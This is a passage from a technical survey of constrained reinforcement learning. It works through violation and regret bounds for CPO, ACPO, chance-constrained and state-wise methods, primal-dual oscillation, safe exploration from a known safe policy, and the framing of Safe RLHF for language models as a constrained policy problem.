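Neural networks estimate the advantages from a batch of simulated steps. The surrogate divides the average advantage by 1 − γ, which magnifies any error in it. At γ = 0.99, underestimating the average by 0.01 makes the surrogate's estimate of the expected cost 1 too low. Achiam and colleagues had a related problem with their more complex robots, where one setting of the estimator made the learner greatly overestimate the size of the constraint's gradient and take unsafe steps. They had to choose another setting by trial and error.

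The algorithm also solves the update problem only approximately. It replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one, then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints.

The third assumption can fail because the theorem allows a policy to end up above the threshold. From there, every policy in the trust region may have too high a surrogate cost. In that case CPO ignores the reward and takes a step only to reduce cost, which the violation bound doesn't cover. As long as the update problem stays feasible, the excess doesn't accumulate, because the bound for each update is measured from the threshold d.

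As with the bound B that Vignola and colleagues assume, no amount of sampling can establish ε, which is a maximum over all states.

### CPO in experiments

In the 2017 experiments, Achiam and colleagues trained small neural networks to control three simulated bodies: a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. In one task, the body earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe strip. In the other, which used only the point mass and the four-legged robot, it earned 10 points for each apple it collected and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb it touched. They ran each of the five combinations of body and task with 5 or 10 random seeds and set cost limits between 0.1 and 10.

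With γ = 0.995 and Δ = 0.01, the CPO theorem allows the cost to exceed its limit by up to about 5,600 times ε. For this bound to be smaller than even the highest limit, 10, ε would have to be below 0.002. The measured excess was far smaller than the theorem allows. On average over the seeds, CPO brought the cost almost directly to its limit in all five settings and kept it close to that level.

A primal-dual method with the same trust region usually met the limit eventually but overshot or undershot it along the way. When the four-legged robot learned to run, at around the 350th update, its cost rose faster than the Lagrange multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations for the point mass but sacrificed much of the reward. A fixed penalty was also hard to set. In the circle task, the four-legged robot incurred very high costs with a penalty of 1 and never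 learned to earn reward with a penalty of 5.

In four of the five settings, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to each step's cost: a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. CPO limited this higher cost instead of the true one, and their main comparison reports the higher cost. In a separate comparison, they found that the margin almost entirely offset the effect of CPO's approximation errors on the true cost, and that CPO came close to the limit even without the margin.

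Later tests have been less favourable. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, gave CPO a cost of 1 for every episode whose total exceeded a threshold, and required this cost to average at most 0.02. In the second half of training it averaged 0.030, 0.060 and 0.041 on three tasks, each with 30 random seeds. Only 2 of the 90 runs averaged 0.02 or less. The excess of 0.01 to 0.04 is far smaller than any bound the theorem gives, but unsafe episodes were still one and a half to three times as frequent as allowed. Such a cost is hard to learn from, because most episodes give no signal.

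### Average cost per step

Discounting is a poor fit for a robot that runs all year. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) instead limits the long-run average cost per step. It first shows that CPO's bound is no use for this, because its excess, converted to a cost per step, grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

ACPO's bound replaces (1 − γ)⁻² with a constant that depends on how quickly the system forgets its starting state. If the current policy meets the constraint, the next one has an average cost of at most

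d + √(2Δ) σ ε,

where ε is again the largest expected cost advantage in any state, now for the average cost. The constant σ is the largest value of 1/√(1 − μ), where μ ranges over the eigenvalues of the transition matrix other than 1. An eigenvalue close to 1 means that the system forgets slowly.

The proof assumes that the system is ergodic, which implies that it can eventually get from any state to any other under every policy. This assumption fails for any system in which an accident is irreversible, such as a robot arm that can break permanently.

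The lemma behind σ also contains an error. Suppose a machine has two states and two actions, the first switching state with probability 1% and the second with probability 99%. The policy always uses the first action, then begins to use the second very occasionally in one of the states. The time spent in each state shifts by about 49 times the average change in the policy, but the lemma allows a factor of at most 1/√0.02, or about 7.1. For a two-state system, the correct factor is 1/(1 − μ), without the square root, and it equals 50 here.

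With that correction, slow recovery from a disturbance loosens the bound as much as a long horizon does. Take Δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, as before. For a two-state system with μ = 0.99 under the new policy, the bound allows an excess of 1.4 per step, even though no step can cost more than 1. With μ = 0.9, it allows 0.14. CPO's bound gives almost exactly the same proportions for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9. ACPO's approach therefore helps with long-running systems that recover quickly from a disturbance, but not with those that recover slowly.

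If the current policy already violates the constraint, the theorem adds the square of that violation to Δ. The argument for this step uses approximations that hold only for small violations, so the result isn't a strict bound.

In their experiments, Agnihotri and colleagues used a much smaller Δ of 0.0001 and ran each method five times. In the apple-collecting task with the four-legged robot, ACPO earned 41% more average reward than CPO while satisfying the constraint. On the more complex Grid and Bottleneck tasks, ACPO violated the constraint more often, though they report that it still did better than the other methods.

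### The chance of a costly episode

Tangri and Calliess adapt CPO to a chance constraint: the total cost may exceed d with probability at most p. Their method uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance that a random quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount, using only its variance. If the total cost has mean m and variance v, the constraint holds whenever m ≤ d and

(1/p − 1) v ≤ (d − m)².

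With p = 0.02, the left side is 49v, so the mean has to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. For a Gaussian distribution, about two would be enough. The inequality requires a larger margin because it has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance.

The bound on how far the mean cost can exceed its limit is the same as CPO's, with the factor √(2Δ)γ/(1 − γ)². The bound on violation of the second condition contains the same factor, but one of its terms is also divided by p and by a further 1 − γ, so that term grows like (1 − γ)⁻³. Like CPO's bound, these leave out estimation errors, and Tangri and Calliess state that no version of their update guarantees the limit on probability. They didn't discount costs in their experiments, so the theorem's bound was infinite.

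The measured results were still good, with p = 0.02 and 30 random seeds per task. In the first task, a four-legged robot had to run without using too much of its battery. Only 0.2% of episodes exceeded the limit in the second half of training, and every run met the constraint on average. In the other two tasks, 26 of the 30 runs did. This caution reduced the four-legged robot's reward to 81, compared with 203 for CPO, which broke the constraint in every run.

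In two of the three tasks, every run ended up violating the Cantelli condition. Those runs still mostly stayed within the 2% limit because the condition is much stricter than the limit.

An earlier method avoids this much caution by assuming that the total cost is Gaussian. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. Their bound also includes a term with (1 − γ)⁻², but their algorithm drops that term. They report that the algorithm met its constraints in every experiment, including tests of a wheeled robot. The Gaussian assumption is risky, however. Tangri and Calliess calculate from the means and variances in their own first task that a Gaussian model would understate the chance of exceeding the limit by a factor of about two million.

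### The worst single step

Total cost is also the wrong measure if a single moment can be disastrous, as when a self-driving car comes too close to a pedestrian. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) limits the highest cost at any step of an episode, with high probability. Its method, ASCPO, turns this maximum into a sum so that the theory behind CPO still applies. It adds the highest cost so far to the state and counts only the amount by which each new cost exceeds it. Costs of 1, 3, 2 and 5 are counted as 1, 2, 0 and 2, which add up to 5, the highest of the four.

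For the expected highest cost, the bound contains 2(H + 1) instead of (1 − γ)⁻², where H + 1 is the number of steps, and multiplies this factor by a sum over all the steps. For a given average change in the policy per step, the bound therefore grows at least as fast as the square of the episode's length. With 100 steps, a KL divergence of 0.01 in every state and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of about 140. This is the same figure as for CPO at γ = 0.99, but the expected highest cost can't exceed 1 if no step costs more than 1. ASCPO's bound on the expected reward keeps (1 − γ)⁻², as do the discounted bounds on variance from which Zhao and colleagues develop their method.

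To limit cost with high probability rather than only on average, ASCPO requires the mean of an episode's highest cost plus k times its variance to be below the limit. By Cantelli's inequality, an episode then stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance any policy can have. With k = 10, this is 99% if ψ is 1, but only 50% if ψ is 0.01. If some policy's highest cost never varies, ψ is zero and so is the guaranteed probability. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance would have given 1 − 1/(k² + 1) for every policy, regardless of ψ.

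## Violation while the policy is still learning

CPO's theorem limits the excess after each update. An engineer who trains an arm on the factory floor also needs to know how much harm the whole of training will do. If the learner runs the policies π₁, …, π_K in K successive episodes, the usual totals are

Regret = Σₖ (R* − R(πₖ))

Cumulative violation = max{0, Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d)}

Positive violation = Σₖ max{0, C(πₖ) − d}.

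Regret is the reward the learner gives up by not knowing the best allowed policy from the start. Researchers look for totals that grow more slowly than the number of episodes, K, because the average per episode then shrinks towards zero. For example, a total of √K is 100 over 10,000 episodes (0.01 per episode) and 1,000 over a million episodes (0.001 per episode).

### A square-root bound on regret and cumulative violation

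Primal-dual methods can keep both regret and cumulative violation near √K. The learner doesn't know the rewards, costs or transition probabilities, so it estimates them from the states and actions it has visited. After n visits to a state and action, the estimate is typically off by about 1/√n. An optimistic learner adds a bonus of that size to the estimated reward and subtracts a similar amount from the estimated cost. This makes unfamiliar actions look better, so the learner tries them.

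In episode k, the learner runs the policy πₖ with the highest optimistic score at the current multiplier λₖ. The best allowed policy has an optimistic score of at least R*, so πₖ does too. Its true score can fall short of R* only by some amount eₖ, which is proportional to the bonuses on the states it visits:

R* − R(πₖ) + λₖ(C(πₖ) − d) ≤ eₖ.

The bonuses shrink with each visit, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K is about 2√K, so the sum of the eₖ grows like √K.

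After each episode, the multiplier moves by η(C(πₖ) − d), staying between 0 and w. If no policy's cost is further than G from the threshold, a standard result about gradient steps gives, for every fixed λ in that range,

Σₖ (λ − λₖ)(C(πₖ) − d) ≤ w²/(2η) + ηKG²/2.

The right side is smallest at η = w/(G√K), where it equals wG√K. Adding the two inequalities removes λₖ:

Σₖ (R* − R(πₖ)) + λ Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d) ≤ Σₖ eₖ + wG√K.

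Setting λ = 0 bounds the regret. Setting λ = w gives the combined bound that the violation lemma requires, and if w is at least 2λ*, the lemma then bounds cumulative violation. In the two-action example, with known costs, w = 2 and G = 0.5, the right side and the bound on cumulative violation are both 100 after 10,000 episodes.

### Triple-Q

Wei and colleagues list three earlier algorithms with square-root rates, all of which build an explicit model of the transition probabilities. Their own algorithm, Triple-Q, does without one. For each state and action it keeps optimistic estimates of the reward and the cost still to come, and it also keeps a number Z, which they call a virtual queue. Restated for costs, it works like this:

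1. In each state, take the action with the highest value of (estimated reward to come) − (Z/K^0.2) × (estimated cost to come). Z/K^0.2 is the multiplier.
2. Update the two estimates from what happens next.
3. After every K^0.6 episodes, add to Z the average estimated cost of those episodes, minus d, plus a small margin m. If Z falls below 0, reset it to 0.

In a run of a million episodes, step 3 happens roughly once every 4,000 episodes, which gives the estimates time to settle before the multiplier changes.

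Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the margin 0.05. A block of episodes with an average cost of 0.7 adds 0.25 to Z, and a block with an average of 0.3 takes off 0.15. Z holds steady only at an average cost of 0.45, which is below the threshold. Summing the updates shows that, apart from estimation errors,

Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d) ≤ K^0.6 × (final Z) − mK.

Wei and colleagues use Slater's condition to prove that Z tends to fall whenever it is large, which limits how much it can build up. Once K is large enough, mK outweighs the other terms and the cumulative violation is zero.

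The margin m reduces reward. Suppose the best allowed policy is mixed with a policy that has slack ξ, and the second policy gets weight m/ξ. The mixture has a cost of at most d − m and earns at most Hm/ξ less reward per episode. Since m shrinks like K^−0.2, the loss over K episodes grows like K^0.8, and so does Triple-Q's regret. At a million episodes, K^0.8 is about 63,000, compared with 1,000 for √K.

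The constants are a bigger problem. In the two-action example, the theorem's margin for a run of a million episodes is about 57,000, although no policy can have a cost above 1. The theorem also requires the number of episodes, K, to be at least e^(1/ξ), which is about 7 × 10⁸⁶ when the slack ξ is 0.005.

A simpler setting allows far better constants. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) combines the same kind of queue with a shrinking margin for a learner that makes one decision per round. Regret grows like √K, and the cumulative violation is zero from some fixed round onwards. For the two-action example, the paper's formula gives a round of about 250,000, whereas Triple-Q's theorem required 5 × 10³⁸ episodes. The learner's task is easier, though, because it sees each action's constraint cost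 before choosing and is given ξ.

### Safe episodes can hide unsafe ones

A policy can have zero cumulative violation and still break the constraint in half of the rounds, because rounds below the threshold cancel rounds above it. If the excess alternates between +1 and −1, the cumulative violation never exceeds 1, while the positive violation grows as K/2. In the primal-dual run described earlier, with two actions and 1,000 rounds, every round was either 0.5 above or 0.5 below the threshold. The cumulative violation was 10, but the positive violation was 255.

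The offset is reasonable for some harms, as with a yearly limit on fuel, but makes no sense for others. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, point out that a self-driving car can't make up for one crash by avoiding the next. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe violations may do irreversible harm.

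Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, note that a learner with "zero violation" can still break the constraint early in training. They suggest reading the phrase as a constant total amount of violation. Their algorithm tightens the constraint by an amount that shrinks over time. The basic form of its slack assumption is of little use because it requires more slack than the whole range of the constraint function, which is possible only if no policy could violate the constraint. They also give a much weaker condition that applies when a minimum length for the run is known.

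A bound on positive violation is much more informative about individual episodes because it limits how many can exceed the threshold by a given amount. If the total is at most V, the excess can be larger than 0.1 in at most 10V episodes. With V = √K and K = 1,000,000 episodes, that is at most 10,000 episodes, or 1%. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) prove in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that, for any fixed tolerance, the share of episodes in which their learner exceeds the threshold by more than that tolerance shrinks to zero. Lowering the threshold by the tolerance during training therefore keeps most episodes within the original threshold. They note that earlier primal-dual guarantees allowed a learner to be completely unsafe in half of all episodes.

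### Why primal-dual policies oscillate

The alternation in the two-action example isn't an artefact of switching abruptly between actions. Suppose the policy changes gradually, and let x be the log-odds of picking action A, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A natural policy gradient step, the kind that Ding and colleagues analyse, and the usual multiplier step are then

x ← x + η(1 − λ)

λ ← λ + η(p − 0.5).

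If training starts at p = 0.5 and λ = 0, the penalty is too low, so the policy moves towards A. This raises the cost above the threshold, so λ rises. When λ reaches its correct value of 1, x stops growing, so the violation is largest at that point. λ keeps rising until p is back at 0.5. By then λ is about 2, so the policy keeps moving towards B. With small steps, p swings between about 0.90 and 0.10 indefinitely. Its average over a cycle is 0.5, as the constraint requires, but the policy at the end of training can violate the constraint by any amount up to 0.40.

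This is why a bound on the average policy doesn't cover the last iterate. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, ran the method of Ding and colleagues on a small grid world with a cliff, and its policies kept oscillating. They also point out that to use the average policy instead, an engineer has to store every policy from training and draw one at random for each use, and that the constraint then holds only on average over the draws. If the engineer draws a single policy from the 1,000 rounds of the earlier run and keeps it, there is a 51% chance that it always picks A.

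Damping stops the oscillation by subtracting ητx from the first step and ητλ from the second, where τ is a small positive weight. The first subtraction acts as a bonus for keeping the policy random, and the second as a penalty on large multipliers. With damping, x and λ spiral inwards to a fixed point. When τ = 0.01, that point is at p = 0.51, so the damping itself causes a violation of 0.01. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.49 would remove this violation. A smaller τ causes less violation but takes longer to stop the oscillation.

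### A margin that shrinks no faster than the error

FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, combines this damping with a safety margin for a learner that has to estimate everything from experience. Both τ and the margin shrink like k^(−1/6), where k counts episodes. The violation in episode k is at most

(distance from the damped solution) + (violation due to damping) − (margin),

or zero if that is negative. All the errors shrink at least as fast as the margin does, and the margin starts out large enough to cover them eventually. From some episode on, every policy therefore meets the constraint, and the positive violation stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors. Triple-Q's margin only has to offset the total error over the whole run. That isn't enough here, because slack in one episode can't make up for excess in another.

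The constant is large because the proof assumes the worst possible violation, H, in every episode until the margin falls below half the slack ξ. The number of episodes in this early phase is proportional to H⁹, among other factors, and H⁹ alone is about 2 million when H = 5. Because the margin shrinks slowly, halving ξ makes the phase 64 times as long. The algorithm also needs a value for ξ to set the range of the multiplier.

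Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, and multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ because the theoretical margin was too cautious. When the threshold itself was random and the learner had to estimate it, FlexDOME was the only one of three methods that kept the violation near zero in every episode. The others, an undamped primal-dual method and an earlier damped one, oscillated and accumulated violation. With a fixed threshold, FlexDOME was still the safest but got slightly less reward. Without damping, it oscillated badly. These results support the design, but the theorem doesn't cover the version they ran.

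### Final policies that settle

Two other papers from 2026 deal only with the final policy. The augmented Lagrangian method of Lu and colleagues replaces the linear price on cost with a quadratic one:

R(π) − (κ/2) max{0, C(π) − d + λ/κ}².

In the two-action example, the best policy for a given λ is now p = 0.5 + (1 − λ)/κ, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, this Lagrangian has a single best policy, p = 0.5, whereas the ordinary Lagrangian gives every policy the same value. With κ = 2 and λ starting at 0, the method's updates give violations of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The policy settles without oscillating, but every policy along the way violates the constraint.

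For a general CMDP with finitely many states, the method needs about 1/ε² updates of the multiplier to bring both the reward shortfall and the violation of the final policy below ε. Most of the computation goes into finding the best policy between updates, which brings the total to about 1/ε⁶ evaluations of the policy gradient. The proof also assumes that an episode can start in any state, so it doesn't cover a robot arm that always starts from the same position. The computation needed between updates grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the smallest starting probability. On simulated robot-control tasks, a neural-network version performed comparably to CPO and a well-tuned primal-dual baseline.

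*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, October 2026), from the same group, removes that assumption. It uses dual descent, which finds the best policy for the current multiplier λ and then adjusts λ. An entropy bonus with weight τ rewards randomness and makes the best policy unique. In the two-action example, that policy picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(1−λ)/τ)). If τ = 0.01, the probability is 0.5 at λ = 1 but already 0.73 at λ = 0.99, so the multiplier has to be very accurate and its steps very small.

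The learner uses about 1/ε² gradient evaluations if it solves each inner problem accurately. If it takes only one policy step per multiplier update, which is much simpler to implement, it uses about 1/ε⁵, or 1/ε^3.5 if the first policy is already close to the best one for the first multiplier. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these are 10⁴, 10¹⁰ and 10⁷. Slater's condition is still necessary. Some earlier methods have rates as fast as ln(1/ε), but Lu and colleagues note that these rely on the assumption about starting states, and that the constants in one of them can be unbounded.

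The rates in both papers measure computation. The main theorems assume the learner can calculate each policy's reward and cost exactly, as in a simulator, and they don't bound the total violation of the policies it tries while learning.

### Positive violation without slack

Slack matters in all these methods because it limits the multiplier. An algorithm with no multiplier can do without it. In Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, the learner considers, in each episode, all policies whose optimistic cost is at most d. With high probability this set includes every policy that truly meets the constraint, so restricting the choice to it doesn't rule out the best allowed policy. The true cost of the policy it picks can exceed the optimistic cost by at most about twice the bonuses along its path:

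C(πₖ) ≤ d + 2 × (bonuses along the path of πₖ).

The bonuses again add up to about √K. None of them is negative, so the same sum bounds the positive violation. This bound does not depend on ξ and requires only that some policy meets the constraint, even with no margin.

The algorithm, WC-OPS, also has a regret of about √K, even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. Stradi and colleagues acknowledge that OptCMDP, a method from 2020, already had both rates when rewards and costs come from fixed distributions. In their simulation, WC-OPS had about the same regret as OptCMDP and considerably less violation.

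The constants are again large. With 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps per episode and a cost of at most 1 per step, the 98%-confidence bound on positive violation is vacuous for roughly the first 38 million episodes. The algorithm also has to solve an optimisation problem over all the visit frequencies in every episode, so it suits only problems small enough to list every state.

If slack exists but the learner doesn't know a safe policy, an algorithm from the 2025 paper by Stradi and colleagues keeps the positive violation constant. It uses a limited number of episodes to find a policy with slack, breaking the constraint where necessary, and then uses that policy to stay safe. The total violation can be of order 1/ξ⁴, where ξ is the slack. For a slack of 0.1, 1/ξ⁴ is 10,000.

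The table compares the rates, leaving out constants and logarithms and taking ξ to be below 1. In the last row, ξ₀ is the slack of a policy that the learner knows to be safe.

| Result | Regret | Positive violation | Condition | Bounds the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | Some policy has slack | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2025 | √K/ξ² + 1/ξ⁴ | 1/ξ⁴ | Some policy has slack | No |
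| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | K^(5/6) | Constant | Some policy has slack of known size | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2026 | √K | √K | Some policy is safe | No |
| Zuo and Stradi, 2026 | √K/ξ + 1/(ξ₀ξ) | 0 | A known policy has slack ξ₀ | Only by bounding every policy |

### Why a learner needs a safe policy to start from

Zero positive violation means that every policy meets the constraint, including the first. No learner can guarantee this without prior knowledge. Suppose there are two actions, A and B. One has cost 1 and the other has cost 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which, and the expected cost must be at most 0.1. The learner has no data yet, so its first policy picks A with the same probability p whichever action is harmful. If A is harmful, p must be at most 0.1, and if B is harmful, p must be at least 0.9. No value of p satisfies both, so the first policy violates the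 constraint in at least one of the two cases.

If the learner also has a third action, which it knows to be safe, with a cost of exactly 0.1 and no reward, it can meet the constraint by always taking that action, but doing so reveals nothing about A and B. Trying A or B with any positive probability would break the constraint in one of the worlds, so the learner must always take the third action, however much reward it misses. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves a general version for problems in which each action the learner takes must be safe. The learner must stay inside the known safe set if, for every action outside it, some cost function agrees with everything the learner could observe inside the set but makes that action unsafe. Its regret then grows in proportion to K.

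When the constraint applies to a policy's expected cost, slack lets the learner try an uncertain action without violating it. If the third action costs 0.05, the learner can try A with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5%, and the expected cost stays at or below 0.1 even if A is the harmful action. The 2025 paper by Stradi and colleagues therefore assumes that the learner knows one policy with slack and its expected cost. They argue that in many real systems, doing nothing is such a policy. This is plausible for a robot arm that can stand still, but much less so for automated anaesthesia, because stopping the drug halfway through an operation is dangerous.

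### Optimistic choices, pessimistic checks

Their algorithm for this case, S-OPS, chooses a candidate policy from the optimistic set, as in the previous method. It then calculates a pessimistic cost u for the candidate, by adding the bonuses to the estimated costs and assuming the least favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data. If u is above d, it mixes the candidate with the known safe policy, whose cost is at most c₀, and runs the safe one with probability

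(u − d)/(u − c₀).

The mixture's expected cost is then at most d. Suppose d = 0.1 and c₀ = 0. If the learner knows nothing about the candidate, u = 1 and the safe policy runs in 90% of episodes. Once the data bring u down to 0.2, the safe policy runs in half of them, and at u = 0.1 the learner no longer needs it. Learning is slower when the safe policy's own cost is close to d, because the candidate runs less often. If c₀ is 0.09, the untested candidate runs in only 1.1% of episodes.

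Without optimism, the learner would never consider policies that it can't yet prove safe. Pessimism limits how often it runs them.

The October 2026 result of Zuo and Stradi reduces the penalty for a poor starting policy. Their learner first searches for a better policy to use as a fallback. It keeps an optimistic estimate of the largest slack any policy could have and a pessimistic estimate of its current candidate's slack. During the search, it mixes the candidate with the starting policy so that the constraint holds. The search ends when the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, or when the starting policy already has that much slack. S-OPS then runs with the better policy as its fallback. This lowers the leading term of the regret bound from √K/ξ₀², the earlier result for S-OPS, to √K/ξ.

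The search can still be long, taking at most about H²|S|²|A|/(ξ₀ξ) episodes, where |S| counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur. With H = 5, |S| = 20, |A| = 5, ξ₀ = 0.01 and ξ = 1, the bound is 5 million episodes, before constants and logarithms.

Some of this delay is unavoidable, and the proof again uses two worlds that look alike. Both have a starting policy with slack ξ₀ and two promising actions, but which action has slack ξ differs between the worlds. A policy that is safe in both worlds can give the two actions a combined probability of only about ξ₀/ξ. Each trial of one of them provides information of order ξ² about which world is real, so an episode provides about ξ₀ξ on average. The learner therefore needs on the order of 1/(ξ₀ξ) episodes to tell the worlds apart, and it loses a constant amount of reward in each of those episodes. With ξ₀ = 0.001 and ξ = 0.1,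 this means around 10,000 episodes.

### What "safe in every episode" means

In all of these results except the one that requires every action to be safe, an episode counts as safe if the expected cost of its policy is at most d, so accidents can still happen. If d is 0.1 and each collision has a cost of 1, 10,000 safe episodes may include about 1,000 collisions.

The mixing rule widens the gap because the expectation also averages over the choice between the two policies. In the example with u = 1, the learner runs the untested candidate in 10% of episodes. The expected cost in those episodes may be as high as 1, ten times the threshold, but the expected cost over all episodes still meets the threshold because the other 90% have zero cost. People standing near the arm would probably not consider the candidate's episodes safe. The guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ, and only if the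 engineer's figure for the safe policy's cost is correct.

Stradi and colleagues (2025) note that researchers use "hard constraints" to mean zero positive violation, a constant amount of it, or even an amount that keeps growing, but more slowly than K.

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) studies the stricter requirement that the learner never take an unsafe step. Besides one safe starting policy, the learner now needs to know in advance which states can follow each action, though not how likely each one is. Otherwise it can never rule out that an untried action leads somewhere unsafe, so it has to avoid that action forever, even if it is the best one.

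## Treating a language model as a constrained policy

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To treat it as a policy in a CMDP, researchers first have to decide what counts as one action.

### One action or hundreds

The chatbot examples used the one-step view, in which the state is the prompt x and the action is the whole response y. The policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The expected cost is simply

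C(π) = E[c(x, y)], with x drawn from the training prompts and y from π.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the token-by-token view, in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. Each action appends its token to the text, so transitions are known and deterministic, unlike those of a robot arm, which may slip. If the cost arrives only at the end and there is no discounting, C(π) is the same in both views.

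In the token view, a cost can be assigned to unfinished text. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to flag an unsafe response before it is complete. Common practice mixes the two views. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers learn one reward for the whole response and then optimise token by token.

Neither simplification holds when the model acts as an agent. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts the single-step problem with that of an agent that takes many steps in an environment it only partly observes. What happens next depends on how a website or a user reacts. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) models a continuing conversation as a discounted CMDP, which brings back the horizon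 factor. Its multiplier ranges up to 2/((1 − γ)ξ), so for the same slack ξ, the range at γ = 0.99 is 100 times as wide as for a single response.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on a reward learned from human judgements. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a constraint on harm.

Their annotators first labelled each response safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then compared responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed answer to a question about committing a crime can be both the more helpful response and the more harmful one. Separating the questions also raised agreement between annotators, from 62% for a single overall preference to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety.

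The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))).

A response that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95%. The reward model is a neural network trained to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The cost model works the same way, except that the more harmful response wins.

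Comparisons alone cannot determine whether a response's cost is above a threshold, because adding the same number to the cost of every response to a prompt leaves all the differences unchanged. Dai and colleagues used the safety labels to fix the zero point, treating the label "harmful" as a judgment that the response is more harmful than an imagined borderline response with cost 0. Under this model, an annotator calls a response with cost 0 harmful half the time, and one with cost −3 about 5% of the time. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by requiring an improvement of a given size over the reference model, so that any number added to the cost of every response to a prompt cancels out. But this limits harm only relative to the reference model, which may itself be very harmful.

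Dai and colleagues would have liked every response to cost at most 0. They replaced this with a limit on the average because the stricter version is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. With the KL penalty included, the problem is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

where π_ref is the reference model. They set d to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the second and third.

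Training follows the usual primal-dual pattern. The policy update uses proximal policy optimization, a simpler relative of the trust-region methods behind CPO, to raise r − λc. The multiplier update is

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(Ĉ − d),

where Ĉ is a moving average of recent cost scores. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes a small multiplier slow to react. With α = 0.04 and an excess cost of 2, one update raises a multiplier of 1 by about 8%, but a multiplier of 0.1 by only 0.8%.

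The Safe RLHF experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful responses to 53.08% of the test prompts, according to human annotators. After three rounds of training, each with new data, the figure was 2.45%, and annotators also rated the model as more helpful. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) tested the first-round model on 2,000 prompts and measured an average cost of −11.64, against a threshold of 0, and a reward of only 0.39. One of their own models, which started from a newer base model, had a cost of −0.58 and a reward of 4.26. The first-round model's cost was so far below the threshold that training had probably not found the constrained optimum, where the cost equals the threshold if the constraint limits the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*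 (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint.

### The best policy is a reweighted reference model

The KL penalty gives the best policy for a fixed λ an explicit formula. Write h = r − λc and define

**π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z(x),**

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm of this formula and substituting it into the definition of KL divergence gives, for every policy π and prompt x,

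E[h] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_λ).

The term β log Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and the last KL divergence is zero only when π = π_λ, so π_λ is the only optimal policy.

In the earlier example with actions A (answering) and B (declining), if the reference model picks each action half the time, the KL penalty has the same effect as the entropy bonus of Lu and colleagues. With β = 0.1, π_λ then picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(10(λ − 1))). If the threshold is 0.1, the constraint holds with equality at λ* ≈ 1.22.

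Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) work out the general case in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. The dual function is D(λ) = β E[log Z(x)] + λd, and its slope is d − C(π_λ). The slope never decreases as λ grows, because its derivative is the average variance of the cost divided by β. A binary search can therefore find λ* using only scored samples from the reference model. Huang and colleagues use the same structure to calculate λ* first and then train the language model only once.

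The formula makes violation bounds possible because it converts errors in the scores into errors in the policy. Suppose the learned h is wrong by at most e for every response. The probability of a response under the learned optimum, divided by its probability under the true one, is

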